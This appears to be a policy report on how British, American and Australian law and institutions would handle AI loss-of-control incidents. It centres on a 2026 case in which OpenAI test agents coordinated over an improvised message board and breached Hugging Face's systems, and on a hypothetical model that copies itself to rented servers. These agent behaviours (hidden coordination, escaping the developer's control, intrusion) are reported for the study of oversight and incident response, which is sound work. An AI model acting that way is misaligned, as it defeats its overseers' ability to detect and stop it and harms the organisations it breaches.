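Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thinks the reorganisation was a mistake. She argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and that three departments will now have to work out who does what. The AI minister's job is split between two of them. Dunlop is mainly concerned about long-term policy, where the old ministry could consider AI alongside other technologies. The move might help in emergencies, because AISI is now in the same department as the people who run COBR. But any benefit would come only after staff had settled in, and the summer's incidents happened before then.

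Parliament soon asked who was responsible. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government had made of the Hugging Face incident, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

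The Cabinet Office made the fullest public statement on 12 October, when it said that the joint work by the NCSC and AISI on agent incidents would require "new expertise and capabilities". This suggests that officials had no settled plan for responding to such incidents then. Ministers will also consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI risks including loss of control. They will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the companies that would have to comply.

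The choice of a cyber bill is itself a decision about classification. It has the advantage of speed, because the government can add to an existing regime instead of designing a new one. But the July incident began in a developer's private test, and no British hospital or water company would have had anything to report until the agents reached its network. A regime for essential services could also miss harm that doesn't involve hacking, such as an agent that misuses permissions its owner gave it. (These limits are inferences from the announcement, and the final measures may cover more.)

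Burnham's office said on 30 November that he would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A committee under the prime minister can settle arguments between departments, which the old science ministry could not. But more bodies now have a claim to be involved, including the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC, MI5's new AI centre, the taskforce and the committee itself. In an emergency, someone would still have to decide which of them is in charge.

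### Detection, escalation and roles

A year before the incident, Somani and colleagues at RAND had described most of the weaknesses it exposed. Governments had no common framework for analysing loss of control, and experts disagreed about which AI abilities could cause it and which warning signs to watch for. Detection depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Companies' safety frameworks differed on when to escalate a problem. Ordinary cyber defences were essential, but might not be enough once an AI system had gained control of significant resources.

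OpenAI's timeline supports much of this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board. In early July, the people leading the response to a related fault did not know about the board, and the serious break-in began a few days later. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. It had similar monitoring at the time but had not applied it to these tests.

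The company has since rewritten its rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because staff can act before anyone settles whether the event is an accident or an attack. It works inside a company that owns the agents and can switch them off, which a government can't do with someone else's model.

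Escalation from companies to governments is less developed. In Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that no current policy on the risks of frontier models would have required anyone to report the incident, even to a government body. RAND had suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting, and had recommended safe channels for employees to raise concerns.

Reports also have to reach someone who can use them. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead when national security is at stake, but under current state laws companies report to state agencies, and some of those laws limit what the agencies can pass on. They suggest a short notice during the incident, so that engineers can concentrate on stopping the incident, and a full report afterwards. The American standards agency's workshop in May had acknowledged that roles were unsettled too.

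### Staffing, secrecy and politics

The problem might have little to do with definitions. Security specialists interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) mostly rejected the idea that AI agents had made the government's existing playbook obsolete. The agents used familiar techniques, only faster and more persistently than people would. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress said that responding to an agent would not differ much from responding to a human attacker. Michael Leland of the security firm Island said some civilian agencies lacked the infrastructure and the talent to contain an agent. If they are right, agencies should separate their networks and hire better people before they work on definitions.

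Most of the specialists quoted work for companies that sell security products, so they have some reason to describe a new problem as an old one with known remedies. They are still probably right about the first few hours, when a defender has to cut off an intruder's access whether the intruder is a spy or a runaway agent. A better definition would not have helped Hugging Face do that sooner.

The explanation also fits OpenAI's slow detection, at least in part. People familiar with its testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that each produces so much data that staff struggle to watch them all in real time. But in early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, closed a route the agents had been using and rebuilt the affected software. The tests resumed, and the agents were back online by 8 July.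 The team had fixed a technical fault without dealing with the behaviour that caused it, as one would expect if responders put a misbehaving agent in the wrong category. This is hard to separate from poor communication, since a colleague's warning from May might have changed the team's minds. A shared rule about what counts as a warning sign would have made that warning more likely to reach them.

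Secrecy could explain some of the silence in Britain. The full national risk assessment is classified, and a minister answering a written question might not be free to name a plan or the person in charge of it. A secret plan could work well inside government, but developers whose engineers would be needed to stop a model would have to know their part beforehand, as would the hospitals and power companies the model could harm.

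Politics explains more than definitions do. The uncertainty about who holds Britain's AI risk register came from a new prime minister's reorganisation, and no definition would have prevented it. In the United States, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that the administration had tried not to make its executive order on AI regulatory (CyberScoop, 2026). An administration that prefers voluntary cooperation will have few legal triggers, however well it defines the risk.

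The effect of a definition is clearest in California. The state had an office to receive reports, a reporting deadline and a company that knew what had happened, yet the office's deputy director said the incident fell outside the law. More staff would not have changed that. Politics also mattered, because legislators chose the law's wording, but once they had chosen it, the state's right to be told depended on that wording.

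## How much harm, and to whom: when legal powers begin

Whoever takes charge of an AI incident still needs a legal power to make anyone else act. Each power has a legal trigger, a condition that must be met before an official may use it. Definitions of loss of control differ on how severe, how certain and how hard to undo the harm must be. Emergency laws have their own thresholds, which legislators set with floods, fuel shortages, terrorists and hostile governments in mind.

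### An escaped system that has hurt nobody

Suppose an AI system has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is running on rented servers in a commercial data centre. The developer can't stop it. It has not hurt anyone so far, and nobody knows what it will do next.

In the easiest version of this case, the owner of the servers notices the problem and switches them off, as its contracts almost certainly allow, and no minister has to act. Legal powers matter if the owner doesn't believe the warning, can't tell which of its thousands of customers is causing the problem, or refuses to switch the servers off because they also hold a hospital's records.

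The table applies five existing powers to the scenario, assuming that the developer and the servers are in the country concerned. The answers here and below are the writer's own reading of the statutes. No court has ruled on such a case.

| Power | Is the trigger met? | Who may act | What they may order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Perhaps, with evidence that the system may cause serious damage | The King in Council, or a senior minister if that would take too long | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including seizing the servers |
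| United States: Stafford Act | Perhaps as an "emergency", but not as a "major disaster" | The president, usually at a governor's request | Federal help for the states |
| United States: International Emergency Economic Powers Act | No, unless the threat comes largely from abroad | The president | Limits on dealings that involve foreign interests |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, section 32 | Probably not | The home affairs minister | A specific action by the owner or operator of a critical asset |
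| Australia: the same Act, Part 3A | Not until serious disruption is likely | The home affairs minister, with two colleagues' agreement for the strongest measure | Information, action by the owner, or intervention by the signals intelligence agency |

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

The Civil Contingencies Act has the broadest usable trigger of the five. An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or else war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. A threat to human welfare counts only if the event involves, causes or "may cause" at least one of the following:

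- death
- illness or injury
- homelessness
- damage to property
- disruption of supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of communications
- disruption of transport
- disruption of health services

A threat is enough, even if nobody has been hurt. But losing control of a machine is not on the list, so whether the powers apply depends on what else officials know. If the escaped system had been trying passwords at a power company, ministers could reasonably say that it threatened the energy supply. If it had only been earning cryptocurrency to pay for its servers, they would struggle to name any serious damage it threatened, even though it would meet several definitions of loss of control.

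The security part of the definition covers only war and terrorism, and in British law terrorism must serve a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. An AI system released by a terrorist could therefore qualify, but an identical system that nobody had released could not.

Ministers who want to make emergency regulations must also be satisfied that the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent. The first condition can be met before any damage is done, because the emergency is the situation that threatens the damage. An emergency could therefore already be "occurring" while the system sat on its rented servers, even if the damage was weeks away.

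Ministers can use emergency regulations to do nearly anything that Parliament could, including requisitioning, confiscating or destroying property and banning specified activities. These powers would cover disconnecting a data centre. The regulations must be proportionate, they expire after 30 days, and they lapse within a week of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. The event that causes the emergency can happen abroad, but the regulations have force only in the United Kingdom, so ministers can't use them to disconnect a server in Virginia.

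No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament. Officials would therefore be using them for the first time, against a danger that the Act's drafters did not have in mind in 2004.

### The review of the Act

The government is reviewing the Act now. According to the Cabinet Office's July progress report on resilience, the review is due to report in March 2027. It began with a public call for views, and officials planned to follow this in the autumn with discussions to identify "targeted changes". By looking only for targeted changes, the government implies that it considers the Act broadly fit for purpose. (This is an inference from the progress report, which doesn't give a verdict on the Act.)

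For AI, the most useful targeted change might be in the other half of the Act, which deals with preparation and places duties on two groups of responders. The first includes councils and the emergency services. The second includes electricity, water, transport and telephone companies, which must cooperate and share information with the first. AI developers and data centre operators are in neither group. If Parliament added them to the second, local planners would at least know whom to contact, and the companies would have a duty to respond. This suggestion is based on the structure of the Act and is not a government proposal. The Cabinet Office's own example of a possible new responder is the regional authorities that mayors lead.

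### American disaster and economic powers

American presidents have wide emergency powers, but the two best-known laws would leave a president without an obvious way to order the servers off.

The Stafford Act governs federal help after disasters. A "major disaster" must be a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion, so an escaped AI system doesn't qualify. The definition of an "emergency" is much looser and covers any occasion when the president decides that the states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health and safety, or "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A president could plausibly decide that the scenario meets this definition. But an emergency declaration would mostly release money, equipment and staff, which are of little use while the danger is a program running in a private building. The Act does not let the president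 order the building's owner to do anything.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict what private companies do after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. An escaped AI system might well meet that description, but the threat must also have its source "in whole or substantial part" outside the United States, and the president may regulate only dealings in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The law would therefore not cover an American model on American servers, however dangerous, but might cover a less dangerous Chinese model.

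In January 2021, President Trump used this law to order rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The law could also be used if the escaped system rented its servers through a company in another country, since the government could then forbid American cloud companies to deal with that company. But government lawyers would first need to find the foreign connection, and an AI system can open an account under a false American name.

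An older law, the Communications Act of 1934, lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers have argued for years about whether this lets the president shut down the internet. The law has the same weakness as the security part of the British definition, since harm caused by an AI system that acts for nobody is not an act of war.

An ordinary court might be quicker than any of these. In April 2021, the FBI obtained a warrant and deleted malicious code from hundreds of private mail servers without first telling the owners. The president did not have to declare an emergency. But investigators must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime, and American hacking law is written for people who act intentionally. If the escaped system had used stolen passwords or malware, investigators could probably get a warrant,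 because those are familiar signs of a crime and they might not yet know that no person was behind it. A warrant would be harder to get if the system had paid for its servers and broken into nothing.

The emergency power to halt a model in the draft SAFE AI Act might fill the gap.

### Australia's power to direct infrastructure owners

Australian law comes closest to allowing the order the scenario calls for. Under section 32 of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, the home affairs minister can direct the owner or operator of a critical asset to do a specific thing. A data centre can be a critical asset if it handles data for the government or other essential businesses.

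The Act's powers begin when there is a risk of an act or omission "prejudicial to security". The Act takes its definition of security from the law that governs ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, where it mainly means protection from espionage, sabotage, political violence and foreign interference. These are all deliberate acts, so Australian lawyers would have the same difficulty applying the definition to an AI system that nobody directed to cause harm as intelligence analysts have when they try to score such a system's intent.

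Even if the minister decided that sabotage was broad enough, the other conditions are a poor fit. The minister must have tried to negotiate with the company, must be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk, and must have an adverse security assessment of the company from ASIO. A data centre owner that had unknowingly rented machines to a runaway model would have done nothing to warrant such an assessment.

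The Australian government consulted in 2026 on loosening these conditions. According to Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), the minister would only need to obtain and consider a security assessment, and the requirement to exhaust other regulation first would be less strict. The charity supports both changes because a compromised model used across several kinds of infrastructure could cause "cascading harm within hours". It also supports a proposed power to restrict risky suppliers across a whole sector. This would help more with a flawed model that electricity and water companies had all bought than with a single escaped copy, which has no supplier to restrict.

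The Australian parliament added Part 3A to the Act in 2021 to deal with serious incidents. The incident must have happened, be happening or be imminent, and it must affect, or be likely to affect, a critical asset. There must also be a material risk of serious prejudice to the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security. An AI system that rents computing power like any other customer may not affect the data centre. If it began to interfere with other customers' machines, the minister could order the data centre's owner to act. If the owner was unwilling or unable, the minister could, with the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, ask the Australian Signals Directorate to intervene.

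### A cyber law for loss of control

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may set a lower trigger than any of these. It updates 2018 rules on how providers of essential services protect their computer networks, and extends them to firms that manage other organisations' IT and companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances. Data centres above a certain size would also count as essential services, according to a July House of Lords debate republished on the website Westminster Brief. The owner of the servers in the scenario would therefore probably be a regulated company before anything went wrong.

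On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office said it would explore extending this regime to loss of control, by which it means autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, gave three examples of what ministers were considering: how to identify and report near misses, reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigate incidents so that others could learn from them.

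Using a cyber law changes what counts as harm. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, ministers have to show a threat to people, property, the environment or vital services. Cyber regulators focus on the condition of computer networks, so a company may have to report an intrusion that has injured nobody. This duty applies even when no emergency has been declared.

The bill also gives ministers a power to issue directions. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes this as applying in circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests". A risk is much easier to show than an emergency. National security here does not appear to be confined to war and terrorism, so a system that nobody sent could qualify. If the final text keeps this wording, a minister could probably order a regulated data centre to isolate the escaped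 system long before emergency regulations would be justified. (This is the writer's reading of the amendment, and the bill may still change.)

The disadvantage is that such an order would go to whoever runs the network. A data centre owner can unplug a machine, but can't explain why the model left, predict where it will go next or recognise its other copies. Ministers would need to compel the developer to do those things.

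The October description refers to oversight, not control, which could cause trouble if the wording became law. In the scenario, the developer might be able to follow everything the escaped system does and still be unable to stop it. The system would then be out of control without having evaded oversight, so a company that read the wording literally might conclude it had nothing to report. A clause covering systems that people can't reliably direct, correct or stop would avoid this problem. So far, the wording appears only in a press release, and Narayan's statement to Parliament used "loss of control" without defining it.

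MPs had raised the reporting of near misses months earlier. In February, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), a record of the committee debate, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether an autonomous or adaptive system had failed in a way that was new to the sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. Asking only about new kinds of failure is a clever way to avoid overloading regulators with reports of ordinary mistakes. In March, an MP asked whether the bill's criteria would capture such failures, and Narayan replied that the bill made "vital updates" to the existing rules. By October, he was promising to look at near misses himself.

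### Where the bill stands

A group of MPs wanted to go much further. Their clause, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have given ministers "last-resort" powers in "AI security or operational emergencies". *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that helped to propose the clause, explains that ministers could have ordered British data centres to shut down. ControlAI says the clause defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability. AI would have to meet all three conditions, so the system in the scenario would not count as superintelligent merely because it had escaped. But ministers would not have needed to wait for superintelligence, because the clause also listed attacks by people using AI and cyber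 attacks by autonomous systems among the possible causes of an emergency.

The clause apparently did not survive the Commons, since Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers were still calling for an AI kill switch in September. The unsolved half is British companies' reliance on foreign technology. The objection is fair, because a switch in Britain would not affect copies running elsewhere. Also in September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were themselves exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

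On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and an industry consultation would follow, so companies would not know their exact duties until later. Telecompaper's summary mentions cyber incidents but not loss of control, perhaps only because it is short.

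*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes apparently the same clause as going much further, giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the clause would address the problem that cyber law covers the network operator but not the developer. It would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Britain, but most large developers want British customers, so they would have a reason to comply.

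The bill was still in the House of Lords in October. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting, agreed thresholds for acceptable risk, and any power to restrict or halt deployment.

### Whether the existing words are enough

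Ministers may have more power than the committee's list suggests. They have no power designed for halting an AI model, but they could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act to halt one that threatened a power grid. The Act is worded generally so that nobody would have to foresee every danger, whereas a list of AI emergencies written in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. There are also good reasons to make intervention difficult. A minister who wrongly shuts down a data centre may cut off a hospital, a payroll system and thousands of businesses, and a government could misuse a loosely worded power against a company it disliked.

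Acting is hardest early on, when officials have the least evidence. To use invented figures, suppose experts give the escaped system a 1% chance of causing £10 billion in damage, and disconnecting the data centre would cost £20 million. The expected damage is 1% of £10 billion, or £100 million, five times the cost of acting. But the Act gives no figure for how likely damage must be before a situation "threatens" it, and a minister's lawyers might well advise that a 1% chance is too low.

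Several definitions of loss of control centre on whether the harm could be undone, but none of the five powers in the table depends on this. Engineers can stop one copy of an AI system on one rack of servers in minutes. If they wait for proof of serious danger, there may be thousands of copies in a dozen countries, and intervention might no longer work despite a very strong legal case for it.

For this reason, the broad emergency laws seem adequate late in an incident but weak at the start. A power to make a data centre preserve its records and isolate one customer's machines for a few days would require less proof and do much less harm if officials were wrong. The British bill could provide a similar power through its directions. American officials would have to look for a crime or a foreign connection, and Australian officials would have to wait for the proposals under consultation to become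 law.

Officials also can't use their powers on an incident they haven't heard about. Good Ancestors makes this point about the Australian minister, who would have to find that a product poses a material risk to national security without any right to see the developer's test results. The charity suggests starting with a voluntary reporting scheme inside an existing agency and making it compulsory later. In Britain, the response plans Narayan described in October are for occasions "when AI agents cause serious harm", so, read literally, they would not yet apply to the system in the scenario either.

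## One definition, a graded scale, or plans that need no definition

Governments could deal with these mismatches by agreeing on one definition of loss of control, ranking incidents on a common scale, preparing responses that work whatever the cause, or leaving the definitions alone because the bodies that use them have different jobs. American agencies have some relevant experience. They have worked with different definitions of terrorism for decades, and since 2022 they have been trying to reconcile their rules on cyber incidents.

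### A single definition

The case for a single definition is mostly about timing. Few laws mention loss of control so far, so governments could still agree on the wording before dozens of rules depend on different versions of it, as happened in American cyber law.

In 2022 Congress passed a law, known as CIRCIA, that requires companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. Other agencies already had reporting rules, so Congress also created a council to reconcile them. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security, which chairs the council, published a count of 45 reporting requirements at 22 agencies, according to Federal News Network. "Everybody is desperate for some harmonization", the council's chairman told Bloomberg News in an interview that Insurance Journal republished.

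DHS recommended a common reporting form and a model definition of a reportable incident. The definition included incidents still under investigation but left out breaches of properly encrypted data, according to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023). DHS also proposed a standard 72-hour deadline for reporting most incidents.

Little had changed nearly three years later. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 48 federal regulations, from 27 agencies, that required incident reports. GAO counted differently from DHS, so comparing their totals doesn't show whether the number grew. DHS had not reported what it had done about its own recommendations, and a forum of regulators that was meant to help had been inactive since late 2024. CISA had expected to finish the CIRCIA rule in May 2026, then in September. *CISA Expands Incident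 Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still waiting for White House review in November.

Companies face several deadlines for reporting the same event. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultancy's account of a GAO panel in July, gives an example from finance. A firm might have 72 hours to tell the credit union regulator, 24 to 72 hours to tell CISA under the proposed rule, and four business days to tell the securities regulator, and each agency defines an incident differently. Panellists at earlier GAO sessions complained that this paperwork took time away from dealing with the attack. Companies have an interest in fewer rules, but the deadlines do conflict.

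Agencies have made more progress on forms than on definitions, apparently because it is easier to ask the same questions than to agree on which events must be reported. Electricity companies can use the Energy Department's incident form to file reports under their industry's security standard, although the two regimes have different thresholds. CISA also expanded its reporting form while the rule was stalled. GAO examined the rules, not how companies handled attacks, so it remains unclear whether any of this has improved security.

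The main objection to a single definition is that testers and courts need different things from it. CISA has already run into this problem with its proposed rule for all critical sectors. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) reports that several participants at public meetings in June warned that the criteria would flood the agency with low-value reports. The government replies that the final rule will fit around existing ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into this, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

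For AI, a better reply is to define loss of control broadly and set the thresholds for seriousness separately. The European Union already does this, with a broad definition in its Code of Practice and a list of reportable harms in the AI Act. If other governments did the same, officials could at least see that they disagreed about how serious an incident must be, not about what loss of control is, though they would still have to settle that disagreement.

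### Apollo's graded scale

With a graded scale, each body could keep its own term and show where it falls on a common range. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research built one from two measures, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to prevent the AI system from doing more damage and to halt the damage already under way, but it doesn't include how hard it is to repair what has already been damaged.

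They estimated both measures from economic cost and plotted the 12 scenarios from their literature review on axes from 0 to 100. The score is 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion), so each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The least costly scenario, at $30 billion, scores 71, and human extinction scores 100.

The team then set two boundaries. The lower one is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This is the highest economic threshold in the 2011 American risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. The upper one is existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

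| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, relatively easy to contain; below $1.4 billion | 0 | An agent told only to find the cheapest option buys it without asking |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage; containable, perhaps at great cost | 8 | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take it offline |
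| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | 4 | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues count only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control. They think that most events covered by either the European or the 2025 international definition are bounded, and that the European drafters probably didn't mean to include deviations. A regulator in Brussels and an emergency planner in London could therefore agree to prepare for bounded events without first agreeing on a definition.

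The lower boundary has less support than the graph suggests. The team inferred that the term doesn't cover events below $1.4 billion because no scenario fell below that figure. But the cheapest scenario costs more than 20 times that much, so a line at $100 million or $20 billion would have sorted all 12 scenarios the same way. People who write about AI disasters also have little reason to describe small ones, so the lack of small scenarios is weak evidence about what the term means.

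The boundary also conflicts with existing thresholds. If an AI system evaded its developer's control and destroyed $1.2 billion of property, California law could treat the event as a catastrophe while Apollo's scale called it a deviation. An incident that killed 500 people would reach the second-highest impact level in Britain's risk register, but its place on Apollo's scale would depend on how much money someone assigned to each death. (These comparisons are inferences, and Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact.)

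Using economic cost for both measures is a more serious weakness. It places every scenario on the diagonal, so both axes of the graph show the same measurement. The team acknowledges this and argues that severity and persistence are roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. But an AI system that has copied itself to rented servers and hurt nobody has a severity close to zero, and its persistence could be very high if nobody can stop it. Scored by cost, it would be a deviation, although deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. Officials also won't know what an incident costs until long after they have had to respond.

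Cost is also a poor measure at the top of the scale. By the team's estimates, extinction is about 18,000 times as bad as the $30 billion scenario, and few people would accept that ratio as a guide to policy.

Measuring severity and persistence separately can fix all of this. Stix and colleagues suggest that severity could reflect how badly each person's health suffers. Persistence could depend on whether the operator can stop the system, how many copies exist and who controls the machines they run on. The international scale for nuclear events similarly covers harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and failures of safety measures even if nothing escaped. A serious near miss can therefore get a rating without hurting anyone. An AI scale designed this way could give the escaped system a high rating on its first day.

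Even an improved scale would fit gradual loss of control poorly. The team left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, and concedes that it may be hard to tell when control was lost.

### Planning by capability

Another approach starts with what a government must be able to do in a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that defence planners have long used. In its example, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Planners can ask who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model, without first knowing how likely the scenario is.

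The method has four steps:

1. **Write varied scenarios.** The team chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. For each kind, they chose three features with two options each, which gives eight combinations to look for. The features for loss of control were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had improved itself.
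2. **List the capabilities.** Each one is an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. The team listed 65.
3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how much it would help and how much harm it would do.
4. **Choose a rule for setting priorities.** A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects. Another might insure against only the worst outcomes.

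In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Loss of control was the hardest crisis to improvise for. In 62% of the capability-scenario pairs rated for it, the government would have needed something it could not put together in time, compared with 36% for cyber attacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes, so a government with only half of them might achieve very little.

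Coordination within government and between countries ranked first under most of the priority rules. But when the team counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, coordination within government qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%. Coordination is useful in almost every scenario, but it seldom stops the AI system. Members of the research team made all the judgements themselves, with at most two ratings for each case, and they describe the results as illustrative.

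Britain could use the method in its existing National Capabilities Assessment, in which the Cabinet Office tested all 23 of the government's response capabilities in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues say that the assessment lacks a set of AI scenarios and that nobody is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best British evidence for planning this way. The public inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024), concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues note that the influenza plans did not anticipate people spreading the virus without symptoms. The inquiry recommended that officials stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, consider a wider range of scenarios, and take account of what the country could actually do.

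The inquiry also wanted the government to abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and government, and to put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. For a large AI incident, that could matter more than a new definition. Officials would not have to decide whether a runaway agent was an accident or an attack to know who was responsible for the preparations. They would only have to decide whether the emergency was big enough. (The inquiry did not consider AI, so this is an inference.)

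This method went wrong when the US Department of Homeland Security derived its 2007 Target Capabilities List from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist threats, and the scenarios continued to shape it long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent this by choosing the features of their scenarios in advance and revisiting the set regularly, but their choice of four crises still limits what they can find.

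The more important objection is that a government with the right capabilities still has to decide when to use them. Mengesha and colleagues say their method covers which capabilities a government should have, not what should trigger further investment. Their ratings also assume that a well-meaning government would know, and agree, that it was time to act. In July 2026 that was the difficult part, because OpenAI's security team treated an early warning as a technical fault.

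Planners could reply that they can agree on triggers beforehand. For example, they could alert the Cabinet Office whenever a developer has been unable to stop a copy of its model for an hour. This trigger is still a kind of definition, but it is narrow, and an engineer can check it without knowing what the model intended. Much of the preparation needs no trigger. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis now, and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators.

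### Leaving the definitions different

The last option is to accept that the definitions differ because testers, planners, intelligence officers and courts do different work. DHS accepted a version of this argument while trying to harmonise the cyber rules. It recommended its model definition only "wherever practical" and said agencies could adopt some or all of its elements depending on their missions.

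American agencies have handled terrorism in much the same way. The FBI and DHS have slightly different definitions of international terrorism, and Congress has not updated the laws behind them since 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HSA@20 Episode Companion*. The two agencies share a definition of a "domestic violent extremist" but count different things. GAO's *Domestic Terrorism* (2023) explains that the FBI tracks cases, meaning investigations and disruptions, because its job is to investigate, while DHS's intelligence office tracks incidents, meaning attacks and plots.

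Even GAO has confused cases with incidents. The number of open FBI domestic terrorism cases grew by 357% between 2013 and 2021, from 1,981 to 9,049, but GAO's web page for the report states that "incidents of domestic terrorism increased by 357%". DHS counted 231 incidents from 2010 to 2021. A minister who saw only the headline would badly misjudge how quickly attacks were increasing. Official figures on loss of control could mislead people in the same way if one agency counted test failures and another counted emergencies.

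Congress tried to combine the numbers by requiring joint annual reports. The first reports left out the DHS data, according to GAO's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Violent Extremism*. GAO asked both agencies to include their figures, but in January 2026 it still considered that recommendation only partly addressed. The agencies had discussed which incidents to include in the next report but had given no publication date.

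The two agencies improved their cooperation more than their data, and did so without settling on a common way of counting. GAO found that by March 2024 their managers were meeting regularly to review how they worked together, and each agency had assigned liaison staff to the other. GAO concluded that the agencies were better positioned to counter threats, but it did not measure whether they had stopped more attacks.

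Prosecutors can also act without relying on a definition of domestic terrorism. It is not itself a federal charge, so they use other offences, including firearms crimes, fraud and tax evasion. They charged 1,584 defendants in cases related to domestic terrorism between October 2010 and July 2021. This suggests that some legal powers for dealing with AI could depend on familiar facts, such as damage to a computer network, without mentioning loss of control. The comparison is limited because prosecutors usually act after a crime or a plot, while a government may need to stop an AI system before anything illegal has happened.

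The strongest objection to leaving the definitions alone is that gaps between them can leave a dangerous event uncovered. OpenAI treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss-of-control incident and Hugging Face treated it as a cyber attack, but it was not reportable under California's rules. Defenders of separate definitions can answer that the fault lay in California's reporting duty, which legislators could widen without changing any other body's definition.

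That answer works only if the agencies can compare what they know. The experience with cyber forms suggests starting with a short list of facts that every body would record in the same way:

- whether anyone instructed the system to act as it did
- whether its operator can stop it now
- how many copies are running, and where
- who has been harmed
- which other organisations use the same model

AISI could then treat an incident as misbehaviour, MI5 as a possible threat and a regulator as a breach of duty, all from the same report. No government has proposed this particular list. Someone would still have to fill in the form, probably the developer, which in July had no duty to report.
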